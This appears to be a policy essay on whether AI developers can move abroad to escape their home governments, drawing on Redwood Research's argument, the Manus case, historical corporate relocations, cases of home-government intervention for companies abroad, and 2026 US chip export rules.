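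A home government can also make it unattractive for a company to move its legal seat abroad. In 2016 the American drug company Pfizer planned to become an Irish company through a $160 billion merger with Allergan. It dropped the plan two days after the US Treasury tightened the tax rules.

To keep a model running against its home government's wishes, a company needs the weights and computing power abroad, along with staff there to maintain and improve the model. Even then, it would be free of its home government only if it could also do without that country's customers, banks and suppliers.

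### Redwood's case that American developers cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop a developer from leaving and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape the government's power altogether, which would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it and stop renting from American cloud providers.

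The legal part of the argument rests on two sets of powers. Under the export rules, sending a controlled chip abroad is an export even if the company sends it to itself, and the government can tighten these controls without asking Congress. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A move would almost certainly require such a transaction, for example leasing a building from a foreign owner. People who break either law can go to prison.

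Both sets of powers exist, but nobody has tested them against an American company that wants to move its own property to a friendly country. For the chips, Redwood cites the ban on exports to Huawei as a precedent, but that ban kept American products from a Chinese company. A court might also doubt that an American company's departure is a foreign threat, although presidents have interpreted that phrase broadly. Redwood addresses the recent ruling against Trump's tariffs by pointing out that tariffs are taxes, while a ban on leaving would be an outright restriction.

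Redwood is too confident that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. In May 2025 the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered the weights of some closed models, so it might need a new restriction before it could punish a company for sending its weights abroad. The government imposed one on Anthropic by letter in June, so a company could rely on this gap only until officials learned of its plans. A company could also argue that the emergency powers law's exemption for "informational materials" covers weights.

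Redwood estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. At 4,000 chips per shipment, a million chips would take 250 shipments, which the authorities would surely notice. Redwood also argues that developers depend on computing power in the United States, where Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres. It found no good figures for each developer, but Froman's estimate of the American share of the world's AI supercomputers supports the general point.

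The rest of the argument is a set of predictions about what others would do. If the company abandoned its American chips, it would need new ones, and Redwood expects the US government to threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any chipmaker that supplied them. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States, so banks would refuse the company too. Redwood thinks a company could survive these losses only if it was already far ahead of its competitors.

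Redwood also predicts that officials, Congress and the public would want to stop the move. It compares a frontier developer's departure to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The Trump administration has been fairly lenient about chip exports, but these bring money to American chipmakers. Officials can also restrict exports again later, whereas a company that has left is much harder to bring back.

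The June directive makes this prediction more plausible because it shows how quickly officials can act. They might fight harder to keep some companies than others, and some in the administration might be glad to see a critic leave. But officials can still want a company's technology while in a dispute with it. Agencies began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, only weeks after the president had told them to stop using the company's products.

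The argument is therefore strong on what the government could do quickly but less certain on what courts would eventually allow. Even a developer that would win in court may not survive until the ruling if its bank accounts are frozen.

### Leaving slowly, or one researcher at a time

A company could try to avoid a confrontation by moving gradually. It could hire mainly abroad, rent more foreign data centres and train a larger share of its models there, and each step might look like normal growth. Redwood expects a backlash against a gradual move too, but gives weaker evidence for it. It mentions that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

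The US government has encouraged some foreign expansion, including OpenAI's data centre project in Abu Dhabi. The project gives OpenAI computing power abroad, but G42 owns the chips and needs American licences to get more. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent still controls it.

Few friendly countries could provide enough computing power. Froman estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the United States has about 75 per cent. If those countries gave half of their share to one developer, that developer would have a fifteenth of the American total. That might be enough to train a good model, but the countries would have to take the machines from their other users.

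A friendly host would also face pressure from Washington. Redwood expects the United States to limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting the company off from specific American services. It points out that the United States pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, and used threats to make allies restrict chip exports to China and sanctions to make European companies comply with its measures against Iran.

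In the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, by contrast, the equipment was already in Western Europe, the host governments wanted it shipped, and the United States lifted its controls after a few months. An ally that had a developer's machines, weights and engineers on its territory might resist in the same way. So Redwood's argument is more convincing about a company preparing to leave than about one that has already left, though that company would still need new chips every few years.

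Individual researchers can leave much more easily than companies can. Redwood accepts that the measures it describes probably wouldn't stop people from leaving with their own money, but it doubts they would remember enough to compete with the companies they left. Mistral's founders, who came from Google DeepMind and Meta, built a respectable developer in Paris in about a year, though it still lacks the scale of the American leaders. Researchers who leave this way start a new company abroad, while the old company's shareholders keep its weights, chips and customers.

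### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

Manus moved from China to Singapore, but the Chinese government still forced it to undo its sale to an American company. Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as research with little human help. It built them on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer and had no huge stock of chips to move. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer for the legal publisher Chambers gives most of the dates of these events.

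| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Beijing Butterfly Effect opened; its engineers later developed an early version of Manus |
| About 2023 | A sister company, Butterfly Effect, opened in Singapore |
| March 2025 | Manus released its agent to invited users |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and core team moved to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announced that it was joining Meta |
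| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry said it would assess the purchase under several laws |
| 27 April 2026 | A security review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumed independent operations |

Manus did a lot to separate itself from China. It cut its Chinese staff when it moved its headquarters to Singapore, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Meta bought it for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion and promised that Manus would have no Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China.

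The Chinese government gave no reasons for its order, and the law allows no appeal. Chambers' analysis offers a plausible explanation. Chinese law covers foreign investment in the country made "directly or indirectly", and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. The order also referred to the "Manus project", which could include technology and people as well as shares in the Singapore company. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), the case is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under the 2021 review rules.

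China could also put pressure on the founders. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that officials summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing in March, questioned them and told them not to leave the country. The Wall Street Journal called this guidance rather than a formal ban, and China's foreign ministry said it had no information, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026). It is unclear whether officials have lifted the restriction. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, since Chinese advertisers spend billions of dollars a year on its platforms.

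By December 2026 the parties had reversed the sale. Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). A person close to Manus told Caixin Global that former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion (*Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). On 1 September, Manus confirmed that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it. In October its parent company completed a funding round of more than $500 million led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

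The technology is harder to separate. Manus deleted some of the user data created since the purchase, but it has not disclosed its new ownership structure or how it divided the intellectual property with Meta, according to a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*. Meta owned Manus for about eight months, and an order cannot erase what engineers learned during that time.

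The American investment firm Benchmark was Manus's largest shareholder before the sale to Meta. It did not take part in the buyback, and the Chinese company Tencent took over its stake. By early December Xiao had set up a new company in Beijing, and Manus was hiring there for a product for the Chinese market. Manus has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China. The law requires the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment, but Manus now has closer ties to China than it had when Meta bought it.

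China did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore. A commerce ministry spokesman said the government supports companies' cross-border operations if they follow Chinese law, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. China intervened only after an American company had bought Manus. The founders had moved Manus's legal seat, headquarters and team, but they still had a company in Beijing and were willing to go there when officials summoned them.

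### Philips in 1940 and HSBC in the 1990s

Philips, the Dutch maker of lamps and radios, moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch colony in the Caribbean, in the spring of 1940 because its managers feared a German invasion. They planned to run the group from New York and have a separate Dutch company lease the factories in the Netherlands from the parent in Curaçao. If Germany occupied the Netherlands, it would have no legal claim to the parent company, and other countries would have less reason to treat Philips as German property.

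The Dutch government wanted companies to be able to make such moves, so it did not stop Philips. On 26 April 1940, two weeks before the invasion, it introduced rules on moving companies' seats. Staatsblad's *Rijkswet vrijwillige zetelverplaatsing van rechtspersonen* (1967), a law published in the Dutch official gazette, later replaced those rules. On 24 May 1940 the government issued a decree to protect Dutch property abroad from sale against the interests of its owners or the country, as United Press Association's *Safeguard of Dutch Property* reported.

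Moving its legal seat abroad helped Philips protect its foreign business. Some of its directors escaped to England and later New York, according to Philips' *Villa De Laak*, but the factories stayed in Eindhoven and came under German control.

The Netherlands lets companies move their seat outside the Kingdom in times of emergency, under the *Wet vrijwillige zetelverplaatsing derde landen* (Staatsblad, 1994). *Transfer of Statutory Seat Within the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2008) reports that, for moves within the Kingdom, a company in the Netherlands Antilles needed the justice minister's approval. A home government can therefore permit such moves and still control which companies make them.

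HSBC moved from Hong Kong to Britain in stages. The bank had operated in Hong Kong since 1865, but Britain had agreed to return the colony to China in 1997. In 1991 HSBC put its business under a new holding company, which was registered in England but at first still run from Hong Kong. It bought Britain's Midland Bank in 1992 and moved its headquarters to London in January 1993, because British regulators had made the move a condition of the purchase. The original bank stayed in Hong Kong as a subsidiary.

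Hong Kong's colonial government answered to London, so it had little reason to stop the bank from moving there. China might have preferred the bank to stay but did not yet govern Hong Kong. The bank also kept its local branches, staff and deposits in place, so the move was much less disruptive than a full departure.

Keeping its business in Hong Kong also left HSBC dependent on China's goodwill. In June 2020 Hong Kong politicians criticised the bank for not supporting the national security law that Beijing was about to impose on the city. Its head for Asia then signed a petition in favour of the law, although HSBC had had its headquarters in London for 27 years.

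Philips and HSBC both moved before the governments they feared took power, and the governments they left did not object. An American developer that wants to escape the US government is in a much worse position, because that government is already in power and can act against the developer at once.

### What would make a move more feasible

A developer would have a better chance of moving to another country if it could do without American supplies and had a host government willing to defend it, or if the US government agreed to the move.

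| What would help | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|
| Enough computing power abroad | A developer trains its best model in a foreign data centre that nobody in the United States can switch off |
| Chips outside American control | A developer trains a frontier model on chips made without American tools or software |
| Weights that are legally secure abroad | A licence, law or court ruling lets a foreign company keep and improve them without further permission |
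| A host that will resist pressure | The host promises electricity and money, and keeps its promise after an American threat |
| Independent finance | Banks agree to keep lending to the company even under American sanctions |
| Consent at home | The US government lets a capable but smaller developer move its staff and weights abroad |

OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi only partly meets the first condition, because its computing power is abroad but still depends on American licences. China could perhaps come closest to providing chips outside American control, but a developer that moved there would be subject to another powerful government and would give the United States its strongest reason to intervene.

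A company could get its weights abroad by publishing them, because the export rules exclude published software. It could then run the same model in another country without smuggling anything out. Its competitors could run the model too, which would destroy much of the value the company was trying to save, and the company would still need chips and staff to build its next model.

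## How home governments protect their companies abroad

A company that stays under its home government's control can ask that government for help abroad. This help ranges in severity from an ambassador speaking on the company's behalf to an invasion. Each kind has its own procedure, and governments usually want something in return.

| Instrument | How a company obtains it | What the government usually wants |
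|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Asks an embassy, a minister or a trade office to speak for it | Exports and jobs at home, and a contract that a foreign rival does not win |
| Export finance | Applies to a state lender such as the US Export-Import Bank, often together with the foreign buyer | Sales of goods made at home |
| Political risk insurance | Buys a policy before it invests | A premium, honest disclosure and the right to pursue the host for any money paid out |
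| Trade penalties | Files a petition or lobbies trade officials | A change in the host's rules, or something to trade away in wider talks |
| Sanctions | Persuades officials or legislators, since there is usually no form to fill in | Support for a wider foreign policy |
| Covert action and force | Approaches senior officials privately, or never asks at all | A friendlier government, bases or a setback for an enemy |

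Companies constantly use their government's help to win business abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), American officials helped companies win $383 billion in foreign business between January 2025 and October 2026, more than five times the figure for the same period under President Biden. The total covers many industries, and nobody can tell how many of the deals would have failed without official help.

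Backing can improve a company's bargain with a host by reducing what the host would gain from a seizure or by increasing what the company would have if the deal collapsed. In the earlier example of a finished mine, the project yields 100, the company could salvage 10 by leaving, and the host could earn 60 alone. The company had spent 40 but received only 25. If its home government threatens a penalty of 30 for a seizure, the host would keep only 30 by seizing the mine, and the company receives 40, recovering what it spent. If an insurance policy instead pays the company 30 when the deal collapses, the company would have 40 without a deal, and it again receives 40.

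But with the insurance, the two outside options add up to 100, so there is nothing left to gain from an agreement. If the policy paid any more, the company would do better to walk away and claim on it. This is one reason insurers normally make the investor bear part of the loss. The threat doesn't remove the gains from an agreement, although the home government loses some goodwill by making it, and it may fail.

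### Anglo-Iranian Oil

The British government had owned most of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, since 1914, so when Iran nationalised the company's oil in 1951, Britain was defending its own shares. It used nearly every instrument in the table. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. It also restricted Iran's use of sterling, and the company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. The other large oil companies boycotted Iranian oil, and Iran's exports almost stopped.

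British ministers also considered seizing the refinery at Abadan, but gave up the idea in September 1951, mainly because President Truman would not support it. His successor, Eisenhower, was more worried that Iran might turn communist, and in August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh.

The agreement of 1954 gave Anglo-Iranian 40 per cent of a consortium rather than its former monopoly. The consortium ran the industry and split the profits equally with Iran, which kept formal ownership of the oil. Five American companies together took another 40 per cent, Shell took 14 and a French company took 6. Daniel Yergin writes in *The Prize*, his history of the oil industry, that the other members paid Anglo-Iranian about $90 million at the start and promised it ten cents a barrel until it had received some $500 million more.

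The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was paid well for property that Iran had already taken, but it lost its control of Iranian oil. Much of that control went to companies from the United States, whose help Britain had needed.

### United Fruit in Guatemala

United Fruit, an American banana company, was Guatemala's largest landowner. In 1953 the government of Jacobo Árbenz began taking land the company was not farming and giving it to peasants. The government offered about $600,000 in bonds for the first large tract, the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

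United Fruit had excellent access to Washington. It hired well-connected lobbyists and the publicist Edward Bernays, who arranged press trips to portray Guatemala as a communist threat. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had worked for a law firm that represented the company. In June 1954 a small exile force that the CIA had trained and equipped entered Guatemala, and President Árbenz resigned.

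The new government returned the land, but United Fruit agreed to pay a higher tax on its profits. Within a week of Árbenz's fall, the US Justice Department sued the company for monopolising the banana trade. United Fruit settled in 1958 by agreeing to create a competitor out of its own business. The timing of the lawsuit suggests that the US government had not acted mainly for United Fruit, although one department may simply have ignored what another was doing.

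### The Hickenlooper Amendment and Peru

Investors also tried to make government backing automatic. In 1962 a Brazilian state took over a telephone company owned by ITT, an American conglomerate, and ITT lobbied Congress to respond. The Hickenlooper Amendment required the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and did not take appropriate steps towards compensation within six months. The United States formally applied it to Ceylon in 1963, after a dispute over petrol stations and oil depots, and resumed aid two years later when Ceylon agreed to pay.

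In October 1968, days after a coup, Peru's army seized the oilfields of the International Petroleum Company, a subsidiary of what is now ExxonMobil. Peru then claimed that the company owed it $690 million for oil extracted over the decades, so it did not intend to pay compensation. When the six months ended in April 1969, President Nixon did not suspend aid. His officials treated the company's administrative appeal in Peru as an appropriate step.

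Other American companies with mines and farms in Peru had good reason to welcome this, since they would have been the obvious targets for retaliation. A suspension might also have pushed the new government towards the Soviet Union. Washington applied pressure more quietly by holding up loans. In 1974 Peru paid the US government a lump sum to settle several disputes and insisted that none of it was for International Petroleum. The US government then gave the company a little over $20 million of that money.

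The law was meant to make the threat more credible by taking away the president's choice. In practice, the threat was out of proportion to the dispute, and officials looked for a way to avoid carrying it out. Congress gave the president formal discretion in 1973.

### ITT and its insurance claim

ITT owned 70 per cent of Chile's telephone company and had insured that stake with the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency. In 1970 ITT offered the CIA up to $1 million to help keep Salvador Allende from becoming president. The CIA declined the money but ran its own operations against him. Allende's government took control of the telephone company in September 1971, and the following March the columnist Jack Anderson published ITT's internal papers about its contacts with the CIA.

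The papers embarrassed ITT and endangered its insurance. OPIC rejected ITT's claim of about $92 million in 1973, arguing that the company had failed to disclose important facts and helped provoke the seizure. ITT went to arbitration and won in November 1974. By then Chile had a military government, which agreed to pay the company about $125 million for its stake.

ITT recovered most of its money, but slowly, and only after a Senate investigation had made it notorious for corporate interference. Its claim also exposed a weakness in state insurance. A company that asks for covert help against a host government may later have to prove to its own government that it did not cause the loss. Anaconda, whose copper mines the same Chilean government took, was also compensated only after the military seized power.

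| Company | Backing it received | What it recovered | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian | Lawsuits, an embargo and a coup | 40 per cent of the consortium, and payments for the rest | Its monopoly in Iran |
| United Fruit | A compensation demand and a coup | Its land | Tax advantages, and later part of its business in an antitrust settlement |
| International Petroleum | Quiet pressure on loans | A little over $20 million | Its Peruvian oilfields |
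| ITT | State insurance and talks with the CIA | Most of the value it claimed | Control of the telephone company, and its reputation |

### Whether companies used the state or the state used them

The economic historian Noel Maurer argues in *The Empire Trap* (2013) that investors repeatedly drew the US government into disputes it would have preferred to avoid. Presidents often refused at first. But investors had friends in Congress and the press, and once a dispute became public, a president who did nothing looked weak. Maurer finds that through most of the twentieth century, these interventions usually won investors fair compensation, and sometimes more than their property had been worth.

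Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, studied American policy on foreign raw materials in *Defending the National Interest* (1978). He argued that officials had aims of their own, which they ranked above the companies' profits. They wanted secure supplies and, even more, non-communist governments abroad. By his account, the United States used force or covert action when its leaders saw a communist threat, not merely because a company had lost its property.

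The consortium in Iran supports Krasner's account. The American oil companies already had more oil than they could easily sell, and officials had to press them to join and had to protect them from antitrust charges. The lawsuit against United Fruit also fits his account. Maurer's account explains Peru better, because the US government kept working for International Petroleum for five years even though it got only trouble from the dispute.

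The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maurer is good at explaining why officials get involved in property disputes, and Krasner at explaining why a few ended in a coup. A company that complains loudly enough can perhaps count on some help, but it can't choose how far the government will go or what the government will do with the result.

In January 2026, for example, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump justified American control over the country's oil partly by saying that Venezuela had stolen it from American companies. He then asked the oil companies to invest there. ExxonMobil's chief executive, whose company had lost property in Venezuela twice, replied that the country was "uninvestable".

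### Treaties and arbitration

In the 1960s, governments began letting investors bring their own claims against host countries. West Germany and Pakistan had signed the first modern investment treaty in 1959, and about 3,000 such agreements followed. The World Bank's member states set up an arbitration centre in 1966. A typical treaty requires the host country to pay for property it expropriates and to treat foreign investors fairly, and it lets a company take the host country to a tribunal without its home government's permission.

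Maurer sees arbitration as the way out of the trap. A president could tell an angry investor to go to arbitration, and the host could pay without appearing to give in to a foreign power. The company lost some of the political pressure it could have brought, and it had to collect the money itself. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay the American oil company ConocoPhillips $8.7 billion, and years later the company was still trying to collect most of it.

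The treaties also cover some losses in war. In 1990, in the first case brought under one of them, a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a foreign investor in a shrimp farm that was destroyed during an operation by government forces, because the army had not taken reasonable precautions. The duty to take such precautions would matter to the owner of a data centre, but it does not guarantee that the data centre will be unharmed.

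Investment treaties may cover only some of an AI developer's business abroad. A data centre is plainly an investment in the host country, but a developer that serves a foreign ministry from Virginia may have nothing in the ministry's country that a tribunal would count as an investment. In that case, if the ministry stopped paying or the host country blocked the service, the developer would depend on its contract or its home government.

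### The export programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The government now calls the resulting program the American SI Exports Program, because it has replaced the term "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office intended to be the main national gateway for these exports.

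Companies apply to the American AI Exports Program in groups. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that a standing group must offer a full package of chips, data systems, models, security and finished applications. The government presumes that the package is American enough if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from the United States. Foreign companies may join, unless they are from China or under Chinese ownership or control. The commerce secretary decides which packages serve the national interest, after consulting the departments responsible for diplomacy, defence and energy.

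Groups applying to the American AI Exports Program must list the federal support they want and explain how their proposal advances American interests (Edwards, *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce offers approved groups direct advocacy with foreign governments, better access to federal credit and priority in export licence reviews (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

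*美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (财联社, 2026) reported that the department had chosen its first 33 packages by 17 November 2026. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a particular sale abroad. Groups applying this way need to supply only the parts the customer wants.

It is too early to say how much the programme helps companies. Approved groups "may" receive support, but none is guaranteed. Priority for licences is probably the most useful part, but only because the same department requires the licences, and it would matter little if applications were approved quickly. The programme also supports sales that companies might have made anyway. OpenAI, for example, had been signing agreements with governments since May 2025, well before the first packages.

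### Threats over digital taxes, platform rules and copied models

Besides export promotion, American technology companies have asked for help against foreign governments. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would work with Trump to push back against governments that were going after American companies. He complained particularly about European fines.

Most of the help since then has consisted of threats. Several countries charge large online companies a digital services tax, usually about 3 per cent of their revenue from local users, and American companies pay most of it. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can investigate such a tax and, if the tax treats American companies unfairly, respond with tariffs.

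| Dispute | What the United States threatened | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| France's digital tax, 2020 | Tariffs of 25 per cent on $1.3 billion of French goods | Announced the tariffs, then suspended them before collecting any |
| Canada's digital tax, June 2025 | New tariffs | Broke off trade talks; Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| Digital taxes and rules anywhere, August 2025 | Further tariffs and limits on chip exports | Left the threat general |
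| The European Union's platform rules, December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies, among them the AI developer Mistral | Barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country |

The threat to Canada worked quickly because Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and the tax was worth much less than that trade. The European Union kept its platform rules. It sells a smaller share of its output to Americans, its members would have to agree to back down, and many of its voters like the rules.

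A tariff under Section 301 must be based on the practice that officials have investigated, even though a president can cite digital taxes and steel together in a single threat. This became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president's emergency powers did not allow him to impose tariffs. The next month, the Trade Representative opened broad investigations into excess factory capacity and forced labour. A resulting tariff would put pressure on a government with a digital tax, but the tax would not be the tariff's legal basis, and repealing the tax would not remove the tariff.

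In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to ask Claude more than 16 million questions so that they could train their own models on the answers. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress. American officials took up these complaints and threatened sanctions.

A 2023 law allows sanctions on foreigners who steal important American trade secrets, but it is hard to apply to this copying. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of customers, so they are hardly secret, even if someone used false accounts to get them. Officials could instead put a Chinese developer on an export blacklist, which requires only that they consider the developer a threat to national security or foreign policy. Blacklisting would hurt a developer that needs American chips, but it would not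 stop people around the world from using a model whose weights they already had.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that both restricts American companies and gives them an advantage. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia. Until the rule, such data centres could lawfully serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

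One of the rule's two main parts requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies from China or some other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites, and they must check who owns or controls their customers.

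The other part requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. According to National Law Review, the exemption depends on monthly reports that name the parties, products and quantities.

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian company each order 10,000 chips for new data centres in Johor. The Malaysian company has to wait for a licence, which BIS may refuse. Microsoft receives its chips without one, and the supplier files a report. But if Microsoft wants to rent 1,000 of those chips to Alibaba, it needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this part of the rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run.

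The exemption therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage with all customers except Chinese ones. It also gives companies a new reason to keep their headquarters at home, because an American developer that moved its legal seat and parent company to Singapore would need a licence for chips that previously required only a monthly report.

Some countries friendly to the United States don't benefit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approval and face immediate disruption unless they already have the other. It also says the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except in dealings among companies the US government has already approved.

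The rule's legal basis is uncertain, because it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to American chips, since it treats a forbidden change in their use as a new transfer. That is easier to defend than the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it stretches the word "transfer" to cover chips that have not moved.

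Nvidia had reason to dislike the rule, since it limits the company's market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the best-known opponent of chip controls on China, but he resigned four days before the announcement, after reports about his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed whom the United States suspects of spying. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This unusual remark suggests a disagreement inside the government.

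China's commerce ministry immediately expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also said the rule went against understandings between the two presidents, who were about to meet in Shenzhen. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion. These were also threats, and the officials named no particular measure or company.

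Singapore was much more careful. Its ministries said they were studying the details and asking Washington how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that they also said they did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, mentioned that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, which helps explain the cautious tone. But she also said Singapore had received very little help from the American server maker Supermicro when it investigated Megaspeed.

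Investors took the rule seriously. IBTimes UK reports that two Malaysian companies exposed to the data centre boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost nearly 20 per cent of their value on 17 November. A host country in this position can complain about the exemption, but it needs the chips. The rule also includes a warning that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

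### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres. AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that drones directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing close to it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire systems caused further damage.

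Amazon divides each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can keep running. In the Emirates it lost two of its three zones, more than the system could handle. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports disruption at several large Emirati banks and at Careem, a taxi and delivery service. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon would not comment, and an American contractor said that classified work stays in the United States.

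Iran later threatened other American technology companies in the region. In April, the Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a data centre project involving OpenAI.

The Gulf states' own defences and the American forces based there were responsible for protecting against air attack. They stopped many Iranian missiles and drones during the war, but others did lasting damage to Amazon's data centres. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively out of service.

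No government appears to have publicly compensated Amazon or its customers. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. The US government's insurer, which replaced OPIC in 2019, sells cover against political violence but works mainly in poorer countries. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but not with the United Arab Emirates. Even in Bahrain, Amazon would have to show that the Bahraini government had been careless, because the drones were Iran's.

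The Emirati government did better than Amazon. In July the US Commerce Department let that government and a list of approved companies, including G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, receive advanced chips without licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department gave the Emirates' key role in the war as one of its reasons. Amazon therefore gained easier access to chips, but no money for its buildings.

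Anglo-Iranian and United Fruit wanted their governments to act, but Amazon had not asked for a war with Iran. Its sites became targets because Amazon is American and perhaps because of one of its customers. A home government's military power may deter a host from seizing a data centre, but it can also give the host's neighbours a reason to attack the site.

### Asking for help by pointing to China

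United Fruit told officials that a land dispute was really about communism. American AI companies make a similar argument when they tell officials that rules, taxes and copyright claims will decide whether the United States or China leads in AI.

In March 2025, OpenAI advised the White House on an AI action plan. It described DeepSeek's progress as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. It asked for relief from state laws, an export strategy to spread American AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also asked the government to discourage other countries from adopting stricter copyright rules.

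The government has since built the same reasoning into its export programme, which requires applicants to name their foreign competitors. According to Mondaq, a bid is generally stronger if the customer might otherwise buy from a country of concern, which currently means China. A company seeking support for a sale in Brazil therefore has an incentive to identify a Chinese competitor there.

A home government sometimes has a national interest in helping its AI companies win business abroad. Chinese models are good and cheap, and a ministry that adopts them may use them for years. But companies would claim a national interest even when there was none, and officials can't easily tell the difference because the companies know more about the technology and the market.

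In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts that AI matters to national security but denies that removing safety rules makes a country safer. He argues that any lead is brief because capabilities spread quickly, and cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. In his view, if two countries drop their safeguards for fear of each other, both end up with more dangerous systems without gaining much of a lead.

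His figure for the gap is the weakest part of his argument. It comes from comparing which answers users prefer, and models that users like equally can differ greatly in what they can do. In the 2026 government tests of attack skills, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was still well behind the best closed American models. A lead of some months may also help if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

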